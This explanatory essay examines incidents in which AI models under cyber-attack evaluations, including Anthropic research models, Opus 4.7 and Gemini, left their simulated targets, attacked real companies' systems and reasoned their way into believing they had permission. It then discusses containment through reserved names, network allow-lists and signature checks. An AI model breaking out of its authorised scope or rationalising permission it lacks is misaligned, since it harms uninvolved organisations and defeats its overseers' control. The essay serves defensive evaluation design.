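Another model in Anthropic's July report, an unreleased research model, could not reach its fictional target, so it looked for alternatives online and broke into the systems of an unrelated company. It later identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. In September, however, Anthropic reported that when researchers restarted the run just before that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other details look fake, it never stopped.

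Google's Gemini had similar incidents in the same series of tests. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026. One was the service of a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the name and found login details for other companies. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three cases. She also said that Gemini had believed the sites were part of its test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

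Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that, according to Google, the model stopped once it identified the services it had broken into as real. Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment and had not thought they needed public disclosure. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini differed from Opus 4.7 in what it did after identifying a real company, although it stopped only after breaking in. But the account consists of statements to journalists, and the research model's 5.5% is a reason for caution, since a model that stopped once might not have stopped on a second attempt.

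Anthropic tested newer models at the point where Opus 4.7 first discovered the real company. Opus 4.7 held back on the next step about 17% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for Claude Opus 5 and about 82% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were continuing another model's transcript, and the researchers sampled only one step, so the figures are a rough guide to how they would behave over a whole run.

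### When the address fails and the name remains

While the model worked inside the simulation, the name and the internal addresses led to the same machines, so it never had to decide which of them defined its target. That changed when it made no progress at the addresses. Anthropic wrote in July that the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target. In September, Anthropic wrote that the model had attacked that target at length without finding the flag, then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. In both accounts, the model ran out of things to try at the addresses but could still search for the name. It therefore followed the name and set aside the addresses, even though only the addresses distinguished the target from its namesake.

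Irregular's engineers coined the name in the instructions for their simulation, and the model inherited it from them, so it did not refer to the real company that had the same name. The real company only fitted a description, roughly "a company of this name with a web application". Attacking it was a case of substitution and could hardly have met the objective, because the flag was a name on the simulated server, which a real company's user list could contain only by coincidence.

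The model's reasoning was not absurd, though. It had been told that it had no internet access. If that was true, anything it could reach was inside the exercise, and it could reach this website. The argument is valid, but the website was also evidence against the premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out 99% sure that it has no internet access. Suppose also that a working service with hundreds of real users turns up in one isolated exercise in a thousand, but in three out of ten exercises with an open connection. After finding such a service, the model should be only about 25% sure that the exercise is isolated:

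0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 0.25

Opus 4.7 tended to keep the premise and assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. The model's only evidence of an arrangement was the shared name and the fact that it could reach the site.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder incidents with minimal real-world impact, including Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. Here too, the model lost the object it was supposed to work on and used a matching one instead.

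### Reference, scope or an open network?

The shared name explains why this company was attacked, but not why any company was. The research model attacked a company that did not share its target's name, and two of the three companies in Google's account were victims only because a search for the name had turned up their login details. In another Anthropic case, nothing had the name until the model created something that did. Without the shared name, Opus 4.7 might have given up, but it might equally have found another company to attack.

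Limits on scope would have dealt with the model's mistake more directly. Irregular said the instructions included internal addresses, and Anthropic said it had set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, because an internal address identifies the target without putting everything else off limits. Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The operator's note in the table supports this.

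Models don't always keep to stated limits, however. Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Opus 4.7 took at least one severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5 in 82%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly took the situation to be fake in some way, so it is hard to say how often a model would break a stated limit on the real internet.

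An open network was the only condition that all the incidents required, so it is the most important cause for anyone who wants to prevent such attacks. Isolating the machines would have prevented the harm, but it would not have corrected the model's false belief about its target. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to a failure of operational security together with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later diagnosis fits the evidence better, because a confused model that cared about permission would have checked whose website it had found.

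### Names that nobody can register

Irregular proposes to recheck the names in its scenarios before every run, because people register new domains all the time. This would catch a collision like the one in 2026, but a check covers only the places searched, at the time of the search. A stronger method is to use names that nobody can register. Since 1999, internet standards have reserved domain names ending in ".test", ".example" and ".invalid", as well as example.com. If a simulated company has a ".test" address, no real company can register the same one.

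A model that doesn't find what it is looking for at a ".test" address can still search the web for the company by name and find a real business under ".com". So the evaluators would also have to make up a name that no business is using. Twelve random letters would almost certainly be unused, but they wouldn't look like a real company's name, and evaluators want realistic scenarios.

An obviously fake name may also make a model less careful. In the reruns of the research model, a fictitious company name removed its already small tendency to stop. So if evaluators use reserved names on a network that turns out to be open, the model may treat everything it finds there as pretend. Reserved names are easy to use and prevent one kind of collision, but evaluators still need to isolate the network.

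### Lists of permitted addresses

A list of permitted addresses can be an instruction to the model or a rule in the network equipment. The network rule is far stronger, because a firewall compares numbers without interpreting a name or weighing evidence about whether a company is real. If Irregular's network had passed traffic only to the simulated company's addresses, the model could not have reached the real company with the same name, regardless of how it identified the target.

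Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. A permitted list partly meets this need, since evaluators can add the outside sites a scenario requires. Each addition creates some risk, though, because a site that hosts material from many people could let the model affect all of them. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has extended its internet cut-off to all internal evaluations, which suggests it currently puts containment ahead of realism.

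The entries on a list also have to refer to the right machines. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The address was still on the right network, but it no longer led to the machine the evaluators meant. The machine that a private address leads to depends on the network, and a public address can pass to a new customer when an old one stops renting a server. An operator could address this by listing each machine's cryptographic key as well as its address.

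The reviewers in the Belgrade case used the opposite kind of list, one of places to avoid. If an entry is missing or out of date, such a list doesn't prevent the attack. A list of permitted sites fails more safely, because it excludes any site that nobody thought of. But it doesn't protect a site that somebody puts on it by mistake. According to the American account, the embassy's coordinates had been approved as those of the arms agency.

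### Checking before acting

To check whether an identifier refers to the object or site that somebody meant, you need information that is independent of how the identifier was produced. In Belgrade, comparing the coordinates with a database could not reveal the error, because the entry for the embassy was out of date. Somebody who had visited the embassy could have recognised it from an aerial photograph, since their knowledge of the building didn't depend on the database or on the officer's estimate.

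For a simulated target, evaluators can design the check in advance. They could give the simulated server a secret key, put the matching public key in the model's instructions, and require a valid signature before any attack. A real system with the same name could not produce the signature. The software that carries out the model's commands should check the signature, because a model working towards a goal is unreliable at judging whether it has permission. Opus 4.7 usually answered yes when asked whether it had permission, and acknowledged that it didn't only when asked who had given it. Anthropic found that a separate classifier, which reviews proposed actions in its coding product, would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions. In limited tests, the model generally abandoned its attack on the real company after a block.

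The timing of an identity check matters as much as its accuracy. Gemini recognised its mistake only after it had entered three companies' systems. Looking at a public web page is usually harmless and may be necessary to find out whose it is, so an agent should check the owner after looking but before doing anything more. Likewise, an agent that guards the vault can read a controller's name freely, but it should verify the controller's key before sending an unlock command.

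A failed check also helps little unless the model has something else to do. When researchers showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it always left them alone but started looking for another target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. Anthropic then gave the research model a working command and promised that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it learned that its target was down, the model abandoned the task within four turns in every run.
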